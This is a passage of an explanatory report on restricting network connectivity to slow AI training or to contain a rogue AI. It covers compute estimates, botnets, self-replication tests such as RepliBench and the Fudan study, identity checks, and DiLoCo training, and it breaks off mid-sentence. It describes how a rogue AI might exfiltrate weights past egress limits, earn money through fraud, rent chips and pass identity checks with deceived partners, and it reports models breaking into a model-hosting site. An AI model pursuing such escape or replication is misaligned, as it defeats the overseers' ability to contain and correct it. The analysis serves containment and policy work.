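# Restricting Internet Connectivity to Slow Advanced AI: Feasibility, Cost and the Effect of Partial Isolation

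## What does it mean to restrict an AI's connectivity, and why might that slow it?

Restricting an AI's connectivity means limiting which other computers the AI, or the chips it runs on, can exchange data with. A restriction can be as small as a filter on one building's external connection or as large as an attempt to switch off the global internet. Some people propose such measures to slow the companies and governments that build advanced AI, while others want a way to hold back an AI system that has already escaped its operators. Both groups start from the observation that advanced AI needs a great deal of hardware and that networks join this hardware together.

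### The hardware

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight, and the trained model is the file that holds all the weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model and can run it if they have enough suitable chips.

Training produces the weights. A developer feeds the network an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says the first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

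Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute (computing power) that training took. But newer "reasoning" models work through long intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more compute and gives better results on hard problems in mathematics, coding and science. So extra compute can make an AI more capable even after training.

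The specialised chips are accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A data centre is a building that houses them, along with the power, cooling and cabling they need. Training puts heavy demands on the cabling. In standard training, each group of chips works on its own share of the examples and calculates a gradient, which is a list of corrections with one entry for every weight. The groups then have to combine their gradients before any of them can take the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, they exchange roughly a trillion numbers at each step, for weeks. When the trained model answers a question, it sends out about a page of text, which is only a few kilobytes. Several of the proposals below rely on this difference in data volume.

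An AI agent is a model plus ordinary software, often called a harness or scaffolding, that gives the model memory and tools such as a web browser so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. Only the model needs accelerators. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today in September 2026 that a harness takes only 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model if its connection to the first one drops. Commercial harnesses are far longer, but a minimal one can be that short. The agent may therefore run in two places at once, with its harness on a cheap server and its model's weights in a data centre on another continent.

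### How the internet is joined together

The internet consists of many thousands of autonomous systems, with no central machine. Each autonomous system is a network controlled by one organisation, such as a phone company, university or cloud provider. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) joins them into one internet. Vermeer (2025) explains how it works in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND. Each autonomous system announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to. The neighbours pass the announcements on, and routers everywhere use them to choose a path. If a network withdraws its announcements, the rest of the world loses the route to it, even though every cable is still in place.

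The domain name system (DNS) translates the names people use into numerical addresses. It is a hierarchy of directories with 13 root servers at the top, which 12 organisations operate through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. DNS is a very important convenience, but a program that already has the numerical address does not need to look it up.

Networks physically connect at internet exchange points, which are buildings where many companies link their networks. Vermeer cites one count of more than 1,000 exchange points and another of more than 1,500. Submarine fibre cables, of which more than 600 were active or planned in early 2025, reportedly carry over 99 per cent of intercontinental traffic. Satellites carry some of the rest. Big content companies also own private links, including undersea cables, that bypass the public exchange points.

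Someone who wants to disconnect a network can remove its routes, break its name lookups or unplug its cables. A computer that has lost one of these may still have the others.

### Slowing developers and slowing a rogue AI

A restriction meant to slow developers applies mainly to training. The companies or states under restriction know about it in advance, and it succeeds if a more capable model arrives months or years later than it otherwise would have. Scher and Thiergart (2024) have this aim in mind in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. One case they consider is an agreement banning training runs above some amount of compute, and they ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was complying. They assume that a cheating government would have plenty of money and patience.

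When the aim is to slow a rogue AI, that AI already exists. Vermeer uses "rogue AI" for a system that operates outside human control and in ways its developers and users did not intend. Responders may have very little time, and cutting network connections can at most contain the AI, which means stopping it from spreading and acting. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, stresses that containment is different from eradication, the removal of every copy. A contained AI may survive for a while, as long as it cannot operate freely, but if people restore the connections before they have dealt with it, it could start spreading and acting again.

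A tool that slows AI training can be nearly useless for containing a rogue AI, and vice versa. A cap on the links between chips makes large training runs harder, but Scher and Thiergart design theirs so that finished models can still run, which would include a rogue AI. Cutting a data centre's internet line in an emergency may trap a rogue AI inside, but engineers there could keep training models on the data they already have.

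### What a connection can give an AI

A network connection offers an AI four things: more compute, more copies of itself, coordination between the copies, and influence on people and machines.

Compute is the most basic of these. A rogue AI that left its home data centre would leave its accelerators behind and have to rent others or break into someone else's machines. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists earning money and acquiring new computing resources among the components of autonomous replication. Developers have a milder version of the same need. A company or state without enough chips at one site might pool chips from several sites into a single training run, which requires a network.

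*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the weights, the application code and the runtime environment, which is the software needed to run the code. The weights take up the most space. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send in a little over two hours. Once copies are running elsewhere, switching off the original data centre no longer switches off the AI. The transfer is even simpler for an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, because a new machine can download them from a public site. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall such a model after its release.

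Copies of an AI that cannot communicate are separate AIs with the same weights, each working from what it knew when the link broke. Connected copies can divide up a task or pass on a stolen password. In Vermeer's account, an internet shutdown would aim to keep a rogue AI from replicating and coordinating. Gruetzemacher adds a case in which no AI is trying to escape. Large numbers of agents could interact faster than people can supervise them, or fall into an automated competition for energy or money that escalates out of control. He argues that cutting the connections between the agents would stop this kind of accident.

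An internet connection also lets an AI act on the outside world. An agent with a browser can search, write to people, buy things and log in to systems. If it cannot send messages to anyone outside, it cannot deceive or hire them. According to the Office of Representative Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and on the way used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services. Lieu is a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act and the text argues for legislation, but its account of the incident draws on the companies' own disclosures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers a much worse hypothetical case. It reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI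 agents.

### Five places to apply a restriction

The proposals sort fairly naturally by how much of the network they touch. From the narrowest to the widest:

- The links between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest leaving fast links inside a group of, say, 128 chips and squeezing the group's outside link until it can carry text but not gradients. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) sets this fixed-group design beside a looser one, an adjustable cap on the number of chips that can join together or on the total bandwidth between them.
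- The data centre's outside connection. An operator can use an allowlist, which blocks all traffic except to approved destinations, or an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave in a given time. The extreme version is an air gap, with no outside connection at all. Scher and Thiergart propose security strong enough to keep a model's weights from leaving the data centre, together with close monitoring of what goes on inside it.
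- Access to rented compute. Cloud companies rent out accelerators over the internet, so they can check who is asking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the example of US Executive Order 14110, which required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when foreigners used their services to train large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
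- A national border. Gruetzemacher lists "national network segmentation" among the emergency measures for serious accidents.
- The whole internet. Vermeer considers a global shutdown, through BGP, DNS or the physical connections, as an extreme measure against a rogue AI that has spread around the world.

Border controls are the only measure listed that governments already operate at scale, for reasons unrelated to AI. Punktum dk, which runs Denmark's .dk domain, likens Russia's isolation to Iran's National Information Network, a state-controlled version of the internet in which the authorities control every gateway in and out. Outsiders can also try to impose a border. After Russia invaded Ukraine, some people wanted networks elsewhere to block Russia's BGP announcements. Sullivan urged the Internet Society to resist that call in *Why the World Must Resist Calls to Undermine the Internet*.

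Different parties control different connections. A chipmaker or an inspector can limit the links between chips, an operator can cut a data centre's internet connection, cloud companies can refuse customers, and a government can restrict traffic across its own border. Nobody controls the whole internet, so unless all of these parties act together, the result is a patchwork network in which some organisations or countries are isolated and others stay connected.

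### The argument in four premises

The case for restriction, as it applies to a rogue AI, goes like this:

1. The AI needs resources that it does not hold.
2. It would get them over the network.
3. People can cut the network in time.
4. The cut harms the AI more than it harms people.

If all four premises hold, cutting the network slows the AI at an acceptable cost. "Resources" in premise 1 means everything listed above, including accelerators, cooperation from other copies and access to other people's machines. Premise 2 leaves open whether the AI could use other routes, such as a person carrying a disk out of the building. Premise 3 claims both that the cut is technically possible and that someone can notice the problem, decide to act and finish acting before the AI has what it needs.

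Premise 4 adapts a test that Vermeer applies to setting off nuclear explosions in space to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He asks whether the attack would damage the AI's ability to threaten people more than it would damage people's ability to keep responding. The same question applies to cutting the network, because the people fighting the AI would also be using the network.

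With small changes, the argument also covers developers. Its premises are that the developer needs more compute than one permitted cluster contains, that it would have to pool that compute over network links, that inspectors can limit those links before the training run finishes, and that the delay is worth more than what everyone else loses from slower or more closely watched computing. The last premise becomes an ordinary weighing of benefits against losses, with no emergency to justify heavy losses.

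Later sections test each premise. The answers may well differ between the two aims and between places of restriction. A premise can also be partly true, because "slow" is a matter of degree. For example, a cut that comes too late to prevent the first copy may still prevent later ones.

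## How much computing power could an AI gain over the internet?

The case for restriction assumes that an AI lacks resources and would get them over the network. We can roughly estimate how much computing power it could gain this way. The amount depends on how much hardware exists elsewhere, whether a large model could run on it, and whether the owners would let the AI use it.

### Where the accelerators are

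Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. The H100 was the most widely used accelerator of 2023 and 2024. Because chips differ so much in speed, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip to H100s by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so a chip twice as fast counts as two H100s. These rates come from published specifications rather than measured performance, and the total includes chips that owners have since retired.

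Some of those chips had not yet been installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The world's stock roughly tripled during 2025. If it triples again in 2026, it will reach about 60 million by the end of the year, so any share calculated from the 2025 total is already too high.

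Ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad.

The companies that build the leading models mostly use chips owned by other companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025: 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. These add up to about 6.1 million, less than half of the total that was probably running. The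 estimates are rough, especially for the laboratories inside Google and Meta, because outsiders have to guess how each parent company divides its chips.

The largest single data centre by compute, according to Epoch AI, is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 1.02 million, and the next three have between 0.64 and 0.82 million each. In March 2026, all the large sites that Epoch AI tracks together held about 26 per cent of the chips sold through 2025. Most of the world's AI compute is therefore elsewhere, though much of that probably belongs to the same five companies.

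Networks let a developer use much more compute than any single site holds. The biggest site at the end of 2025 held about 470,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI was using well over three times that, so its compute must have been spread over several sites. Whether it could use them all for one training run depends on decentralised training.

### Home computers, botnets and volunteers

A rogue AI might have trouble getting into professional data centres, so people often suggest that it would spread through ordinary computers instead. Peddie (2026), in *Q2'26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, counts 12.5 million PC graphics cards shipped in the second quarter of 2026 and forecasts that 193 million will be in use by 2030. If each card lasts four years, shipments at that rate would put about 200 million in use, so the forecast is also a fair guide to the number in use today.

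Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its totals. A common mid-range card of recent years does about 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a twentieth of an H100's rate. If that were the average, 200 million cards would equal 10 million H100s, or half of all the accelerators sold through 2025. This estimate is generous because many cards are older and slower. Even so, home hardware is in theory a large reserve of computing power, and nobody could inspect it the way they could inspect a few hundred data centres.

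The difficulty is in collecting this computing power. Botnets, networks of machines that criminals have infected and control remotely, give some idea of how much an intruder can gather. In May 2024 the US Justice Department announced the takedown of 911 S5, which the director of the FBI called probably the largest botnet ever. It had involved more than 19 million internet addresses, but that number built up over years, and an address is not necessarily a separate machine. If a tenth of the addresses had been computers with a mid-range graphics card, all switched on at once, they would have matched about 95,000 H100s, less than a tenth of Colossus 2.

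Other botnets consist of much weaker devices. In 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, which had infected more than 10 million devices running uncertified versions of Android, many of them cheap television boxes. If each device performed a trillion operations a second, again a generous assumption, the whole botnet would have the computing power of about 5,000 H100s. Such devices are poorly suited to running a large model. Botnet operators value them for their internet connections, which can be used to hide where traffic comes from or to flood a website.

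Members of Folding@home, one of the largest voluntary efforts in the history of computing, willingly lend their computers' spare time to simulate proteins. Membership surged during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, and in April 2020 the project reported a peak of about 2.4 exaflops, or 2.4 billion billion calculations a second. That was more than the 500 fastest listed supercomputers combined. Because the simulations needed more precision than AI models do, the peak is best compared with an H100's single-precision speed of about 67 trillion calculations a second. On that basis, it equalled some 36,000 H100s, or about 3 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 today.

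Folding@home also had a suitable task, because each volunteer's computer could work on its own piece of a simulation for hours without exchanging data with the others. Home computers running a large AI model together would have to exchange data much more often.

### What one copy needs

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 42 consumer cards with 24 gigabytes each. In practice it needs somewhat more, because the chips also have to store the model's intermediate results from the text it has processed so far.

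Most home machines have less than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. In a July 2026 survey of people who use the games platform Steam, 25.9 per cent had 16 gigabytes and most had 12 or less, according to Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026). HotHardware suspects that the 16-gigabyte share is too high, since the survey may count ordinary memory that some machines share with their graphics chip.

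Now suppose the 42 cards are in 42 different homes. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each token has to pass through all the model's layers in order. The first card does its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on until the last card produces the token and sends it back to the first. If each hop takes 50 milliseconds, the delay for one token is

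42 × 0.05 seconds = 2.1 seconds.

That leaves out the time the cards spend calculating. A reasoning model might write 10,000 tokens of intermediate steps on a hard problem, which would take almost six hours. At 50 tokens a second, a plausible speed in a data centre, it would take a little over three minutes. Known methods for getting several tokens out of a single pass could make the slower setup a few times faster, but not a hundred times faster.

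The cards would be idle for most of those six hours. While a card waits for its next piece of work, it can handle other conversations, and it can process many of them together, as data centres also do. This is called batching. It raises the total number of tokens the system writes per second, but it does not speed up a single chain of thought, because the model cannot start on a token until it knows the one before. Running a thousand chains in parallel may answer a thousand questions, but each answer still takes six hours.

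Home upload speeds also limit the chain's total output. For each token, a large model might pass about 10,000 numbers, or 20 kilobytes, from one home to the next. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second could carry this data for about 125 tokens a second. The chain could therefore write at most 125 tokens a second across all its conversations, enough for roughly 260 slow chains of thought. Reading 100,000 tokens of documents or code would require each home to upload 2 gigabytes, which would take 13 minutes.

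Reliability is also a problem. If each of the 42 homes is online 99 per cent of the time, all of them are online together only about two-thirds of the time. Spare machines would help, but the system would then need more memory and coordination.

Smaller models change the sum a great deal:

| Model | Memory for weights | 80 GB chips | 24 GB cards | Delay per token with each 24 GB card in a different home |
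|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights, one byte each | 1,000 GB | 13 | 42 | 2.1 seconds |
| 1 trillion weights, half a byte each | 500 GB | 7 | 21 | 1.05 seconds |
| 100 billion weights, one byte each | 100 GB | 2 | 5 | 0.25 seconds |
| 20 billion weights, one byte each | 20 GB | 1 | 1 | no network delay |

The model in the last row runs on one good gaming card, so computers in scattered homes could each run a separate copy at full speed. Storing weights at lower precision often reduces capability only modestly, but a model with a fiftieth of the weights is usually much weaker than the best model of its day. It may still be good enough for plenty of harmful work, and small models keep improving.

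In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) hope that a global system for monitoring compute could leave out consumer computers, unless advanced models have already spread or better algorithms have made dangerous work possible with little compute. They also rate consumer hardware monitoring as low in technical readiness, meaning it lacks even working prototypes.

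A rogue AI would be harder to contain because one copy of a very large model needs so few chips. The thirteen 80-gigabyte chips in the table fit in two ordinary servers, which hold eight each. Two servers in one room would avoid the delays described above. With cooling and other overheads, 16 H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as about 18 American homes. Epoch AI finds data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that those under 100 megawatts are harder to spot. The two servers would use less than a four-thousandth of that. Running a single copy takes a tiny share of the world's compute, so a rogue AI could survive without a million home computers.

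### From one copy to a population

METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, explained why AI gaining computing power over the internet is a concern in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. The scenario begins when a model's weights get out, whether through theft, open publication or the model's own efforts. Agents running on those weights earn money, for instance through fraud, and spend it on compute to run more agents, which earn more money. The population avoids shutdown and grows until it is large enough to do serious damage.

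METR found no decisive barrier to this growth and thought the population could reach the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. It also expected the authorities to struggle to shut down agents that had spread themselves over many hidden clusters of chips. METR was describing a possible future and did not report that any model of the time could do this.

If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the 16 chips for one copy of the trillion-weight model cost about $420,000 a year, and a hundred copies cost $42 million. Each copy can process many chains of thought in a batch, so a hundred copies might amount to several thousand agents. Criminal groups already take in sums on the order of $42 million a year. To pay for the chips, the agents would have to earn a similar amount while competing with human criminals and other people's AI.

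Since then, some steps in METR's chain have become easier and others harder. The weights no longer have to escape in every case, because open-weight models such as DeepSeek's are, in Epoch AI's judgement, "not too far behind in quality". The world also has several times as many accelerators as in 2024. But a rogue population would have to bid for chips against OpenAI and Anthropic, which have been buying so much capacity that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026.

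An AI's chance of growing also depends on how hard people look for it. Barnett and colleagues argue that limits on who can obtain model weights are essential to most plans for halting dangerous AI, because controlling powerful models may be impossible once they have spread. METR's scenario supports this argument, since each new hidden cluster takes the agents little effort to add but creates a lot of work for investigators, who must find them all.

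### Tests of self-replication

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks separately test four abilities an AI would need in order to replicate itself: obtaining money and compute, getting hold of model weights and moving them out, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running for a long time. The institute tested five leading models on these tasks in controlled settings.

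The best of the five models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families. That fell to 9 when the researchers kept only the hardest version of each task. The models could start up rented servers and copy weights out past simple security, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that some providers run and to build lasting deployments. The researchers concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of replicating itself, but that the ability could soon emerge if models improved in the remaining areas or had human help.

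Allowing ten attempts is lenient for some steps and reasonable for others. A failed identity check might close an account and alert the provider, so an AI could not always try again. But a population of agents gets many attempts, and only one has to succeed. Testing the steps separately also gives little evidence of whether an AI could complete them all in a row. If an AI had an 80 per cent chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only 41 per cent of the time.

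The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the success rate on its self-replication tests at about 5 per cent for models from 2023 and about 60 per cent for the best models of 2025. The report stressed that the test environments were simplified and that the models would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The rise was fast, though, and the best models of late 2026 are well ahead of the ones tested.

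Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had made a much stronger claim in December 2024, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two open-weight models an agent harness and told them to replicate. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights succeeded in five of its ten trials, and a Qwen model with 72 billion weights succeeded in nine. But the models already had their own weights and suitable hardware to run them on. They did not have to earn money, get past security or persuade a company to rent them a server. The Fudan result shows that an AI with everything it needs can start a second copy fairly easily. The British tests suggest that getting those things is the hard part, and a restriction could make it harder.

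### Identity checks and remote access

Because a few companies own most of the chips, checks by cloud providers could cover a lot of compute. Providers usually ask for some proof of payment and identity before renting out large numbers of accelerators, to prevent fraud and unpaid bills, but practices vary.

The United States has come close to making identity checks compulsory. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the cloud provisions of Executive Order 14110, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The rule also rests on an order Trump signed in January 2021, at the end of his first term, to stop foreign hackers from using American servers.

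American export controls have a related gap. They were written for goods that cross a border, so a Chinese company barred from importing a chip may still be able to use the same chip over the internet, for instance in a Malaysian data centre. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control such use. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate, which must also approve it. The department already has some narrower powers. In May 2025 it warned that providers may need a licence if they know that a Chinese customer will use the compute to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

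Both measures aim to slow developers, and they look useful for that. A foreign company will find it hard to hide that it is renting 100,000 accelerators for several months, and only a few dozen providers could supply them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Chinese firms can rent compute offshore, so they can use more than the 5 per cent of the world's chips that they own. How much more is unknown, so the benefit of cutting off offshore rental is hard to estimate.

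The same laws do much less against a rogue AI. They require checks on whether a customer is foreign, which an AI with a willing or deceived American partner would pass. The AI would also need few chips. The trillion-weight model needs 13, and even if the five biggest owners refused every suspicious customer, the other 29 per cent of the stock would still come to almost 6 million H100-equivalents. Identity checks would have to extend to small providers in many countries before they could reliably stop a single copy, although much looser checks might keep a population from growing quickly. Models struggled with identity checks in the British tests, which is some evidence that even imperfect checks cause delay.

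### What would an AI in a large data centre gain?

One objection is that the most capable AI systems already run in the world's largest data centres, so they would seem to have little reason to use scattered machines elsewhere.

The objection is largely right about the amount of compute. One per cent of Colossus 2 is about 11,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the generous estimate for 10 million infected television boxes. The chips also have fast links between them, so they can run the biggest models at full speed. An AI that could secretly use that 1 per cent would be worse off with a botnet instead. The data centre would have an even greater advantage for training a better successor, because the gradients exchanged during training are much larger than the messages that pass between cards when a finished model runs.

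It is less accurate about the other large data centres. Even using the 2025 total, the rest of the world has at least 17 times as much compute as Colossus 2. An AI that broke into several more sites of that size, or took over the accounts of a company that rents them, could multiply its computing power. But those chips already have paying users, who would notice if much of their capacity disappeared. An AI would probably have to use only a little capacity at each site or move quickly.

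Another problem with the objection is that the AI does not control the data centre's chips. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, and a model running there gets the chips that its operators assign to it. Those operators can stop the model within minutes if they become suspicious. They cannot switch off a copy on two rented servers, though it has far less compute. Internet access mostly gives an AI in this position independence from its operators, along with the accounts, money and human contacts it needs to keep its new machines running. Unless its weights are already public, it first has to get a terabyte of them past any limit on outgoing data.

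Since August 2024, the compute in the world's largest data centre has doubled about every seven months, though Epoch AI expects little growth beyond Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. A rogue AI with a fixed supply of chips would fall behind the systems that developers run, and defenders could use those systems against it. To keep up, it would have to expand at a similar rate, and that expansion would draw attention.

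The objection hardly applies to an AI that starts outside a data centre. A stolen or open-weight model begins with whatever hardware its first user has, and it could reach nearly all other chips only over a network. Restricting connectivity would therefore matter most for the systems that start with the least hardware, which today are usually somewhat less capable than the best systems.

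## Would slower links stop AI from being trained across many sites?

OpenAI rents chips at several sites, and a country short of chips might want to pool the ones it has in different places. Until a few years ago, training needed fast links, so slowing the links between sites would have stopped either of them from training one model on all its chips. Researchers have since found ways to train with far less communication, though these methods use some extra compute. Whether slower links would prevent training across sites now depends on how slow the links are and how much extra compute the developer can spare.

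### The arithmetic of sending updates

In standard training, a form of data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, and the groups combine their gradients after every step. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, calls these exchanges global barriers, which keep the copies from drifting apart. Copies of a finished model don't need such exchanges, since each can answer its own users without communicating with the others.

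Take a model with 100 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one update is 200 gigabytes. On a link of one gigabit per second, sending it takes

200 × 8 ÷ 1 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

If one step of calculation takes 10 seconds, sending an update after every step makes the run about 160 times slower, which is hopeless. Now suppose that each group works alone for 500 steps before it sends anything. It calculates for 83 minutes and then sends for 27, so its chips are busy about three-quarters of the time. The same sum for other speeds gives:

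| Link between groups | Time to send 200 GB | Chips busy, sending every step | Chips busy, sending every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits/s | 4 seconds | 71% | 99.9% |
| 10 gigabits/s | 2.7 minutes | 6% | 97% |
| 1 gigabit/s | 27 minutes | 0.6% | 76% |
| 100 megabits/s | 4.4 hours | 0.06% | 24% |
| 1 megabit/s | 18.5 days | under 0.001% | 0.3% |

*The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, gives speeds of over 400 gigabits per second for links inside data centres and under 10 for links between sites. The transfer times in the table are for a group that can send its own update and receive the average at the same time. They double if the group has to do one after the other.

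Home connections are slower still. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second and a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights. Each exchange would then take about eight days, and the whole training run 5,000 years.

Experiments on small models show the same problem. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) tested a model of 800 million weights with a related method, which splits long texts between machines. Training ran more than 20 times slower over internet links of 300 megabits per second than over a data centre's 100-gigabit links. Finishing the slow run would have taken more than 150 days, so the researchers measured only its speed. When they compressed the data sent between machines, the model trained over slow links matched the quality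 of the one trained over fast links.

### How DiLoCo gets by with fewer exchanges

The idea of working alone for hundreds of steps has an obvious flaw. The copies see different examples, so after 500 steps they have become different models, and a plain average of them may be worse than one model trained normally. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a way to combine them that loses little. The name is short for "distributed low-communication" training, and most later methods build on it. One round goes like this:

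1. Every site starts from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps, say 500, on its own share of the data. It uses an ordinary training algorithm and sends nothing to the others.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved. Site i now has weights θᵢ, so its change is θ − θᵢ.
4. The sites average their changes. With k sites, the average is Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + … + (θ − θₖ)] ÷ k.
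5. An outer update applies Δ to the shared weights, and the next round starts from the result.

If the outer update only subtracted Δ from θ, the new weights would be the average of the copies. Douillard and colleagues instead treated Δ as a gradient and used momentum, which carries some of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one. Changes that the sites' copies share round after round build up, while changes that differ between them tend to cancel. This gave the best results of the outer updates they tried.

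In Douillard and colleagues' main experiment, eight sites trained a model of 150 million weights and exchanged their changes to it every 500 steps. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 15.02 with DiLoCo and 15.30 with conventional training on the same compute and data. DiLoCo also communicated 500 times less. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent. However, the models were tiny, with at most 400 million weights. All the main runs also began from a model that had already had 24,000 steps of normal training, although starting from scratch made only a slight difference.

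The method also gets less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI calculates from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a centralised one, though this extrapolates a long way from eight sites.

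DiLoCo reduces the total data sent but still sends it in bursts while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. Each number sent can also shrink from 32 bits to 4. Epoch AI estimates that these methods together reduce communication about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

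With these savings, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, which a one-gigabit-per-second link can send in 67 minutes. That is less than the 83 minutes of calculation, so in principle the chips never have to sit idle. A business can rent a line that fast almost anywhere.

Google's April 2026 version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, also tolerates sites that fall behind or drop out. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready and does not wait for the rest. With eight groups, models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights did about as well on standard tests as conventionally trained ones. The 5-billion model averaged 69.8 on the text tests, against 70.1 for the conventionally trained model. A loss of the size Epoch AI calculates might hardly show in such scores. The Google team also finds that the method compares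 better with conventional training as models grow.

The team then simulated failures in a system of 1.2 million chips, each breaking down about once a year. With the chips split into eight separate groups, the system spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, against 58 per cent for a conventional run that could continue without its broken chips. The real experiments used only thousands of chips and tested chip failures rather than cut cables, but the central program would presumably handle a site that lost its connection for an hour in much the same way. The other sites would carry on, and the missing one would catch up when it came back. Brief or occasional disconnections would therefore do little to slow such a run.

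*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also reports an experiment with "scavenging", which means borrowing idle chips for part of a run. The team started with four groups of chips and at times used up to 16. This cut the training time of a 2-billion-parameter model by 38 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for conventional training with the same extra chips. Groups with different generations of chip could also work together. Both features would help a developer with mixed hardware in several places.

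Quality suffers more when links are very slow. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested a model of 1.5 billion weights over links of 100 and 200 megabits per second. Conventional training kept the chips busy 1 per cent of the time. The fastest alternative kept them busy 56 per cent of the time on the slower link and all of the time on the faster one, but its perplexity was worse, at about 19.4 against 17.5 for conventional training. "Gossip" means that each copy of the model exchanges updates with a few others, with no central collection point. *SPICE* (2026) reports that when bandwidth is tight, sending fewer numbers to more partners works better than the reverse. Researchers are still finding improvements like this, so any link limit set today may be too loose in a few years.

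### How large are the runs so far?

People have been training models over the internet for several years. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early project in which volunteers with consumer hardware took 22 days to finish a training run that would have taken a standard eight-chip server more than three months.

In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 eight-chip machines at a time across three continents. According to Epoch AI, the machines worked for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and then spent 7 minutes exchanging 8-bit updates, so they were calculating about 84 per cent of the time. The model performed about as well as one that another developer had trained with similar compute around the same time, which suggests that the slow links did little damage.

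In 2026, *Covenant-72B* (2026) described a model with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Its developers call it the largest collaborative decentralised run to date. Each participant had eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators and compressed its updates more than 146-fold. Participants could join and leave as they liked, and the organisers did not vet them in advance. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the run used about

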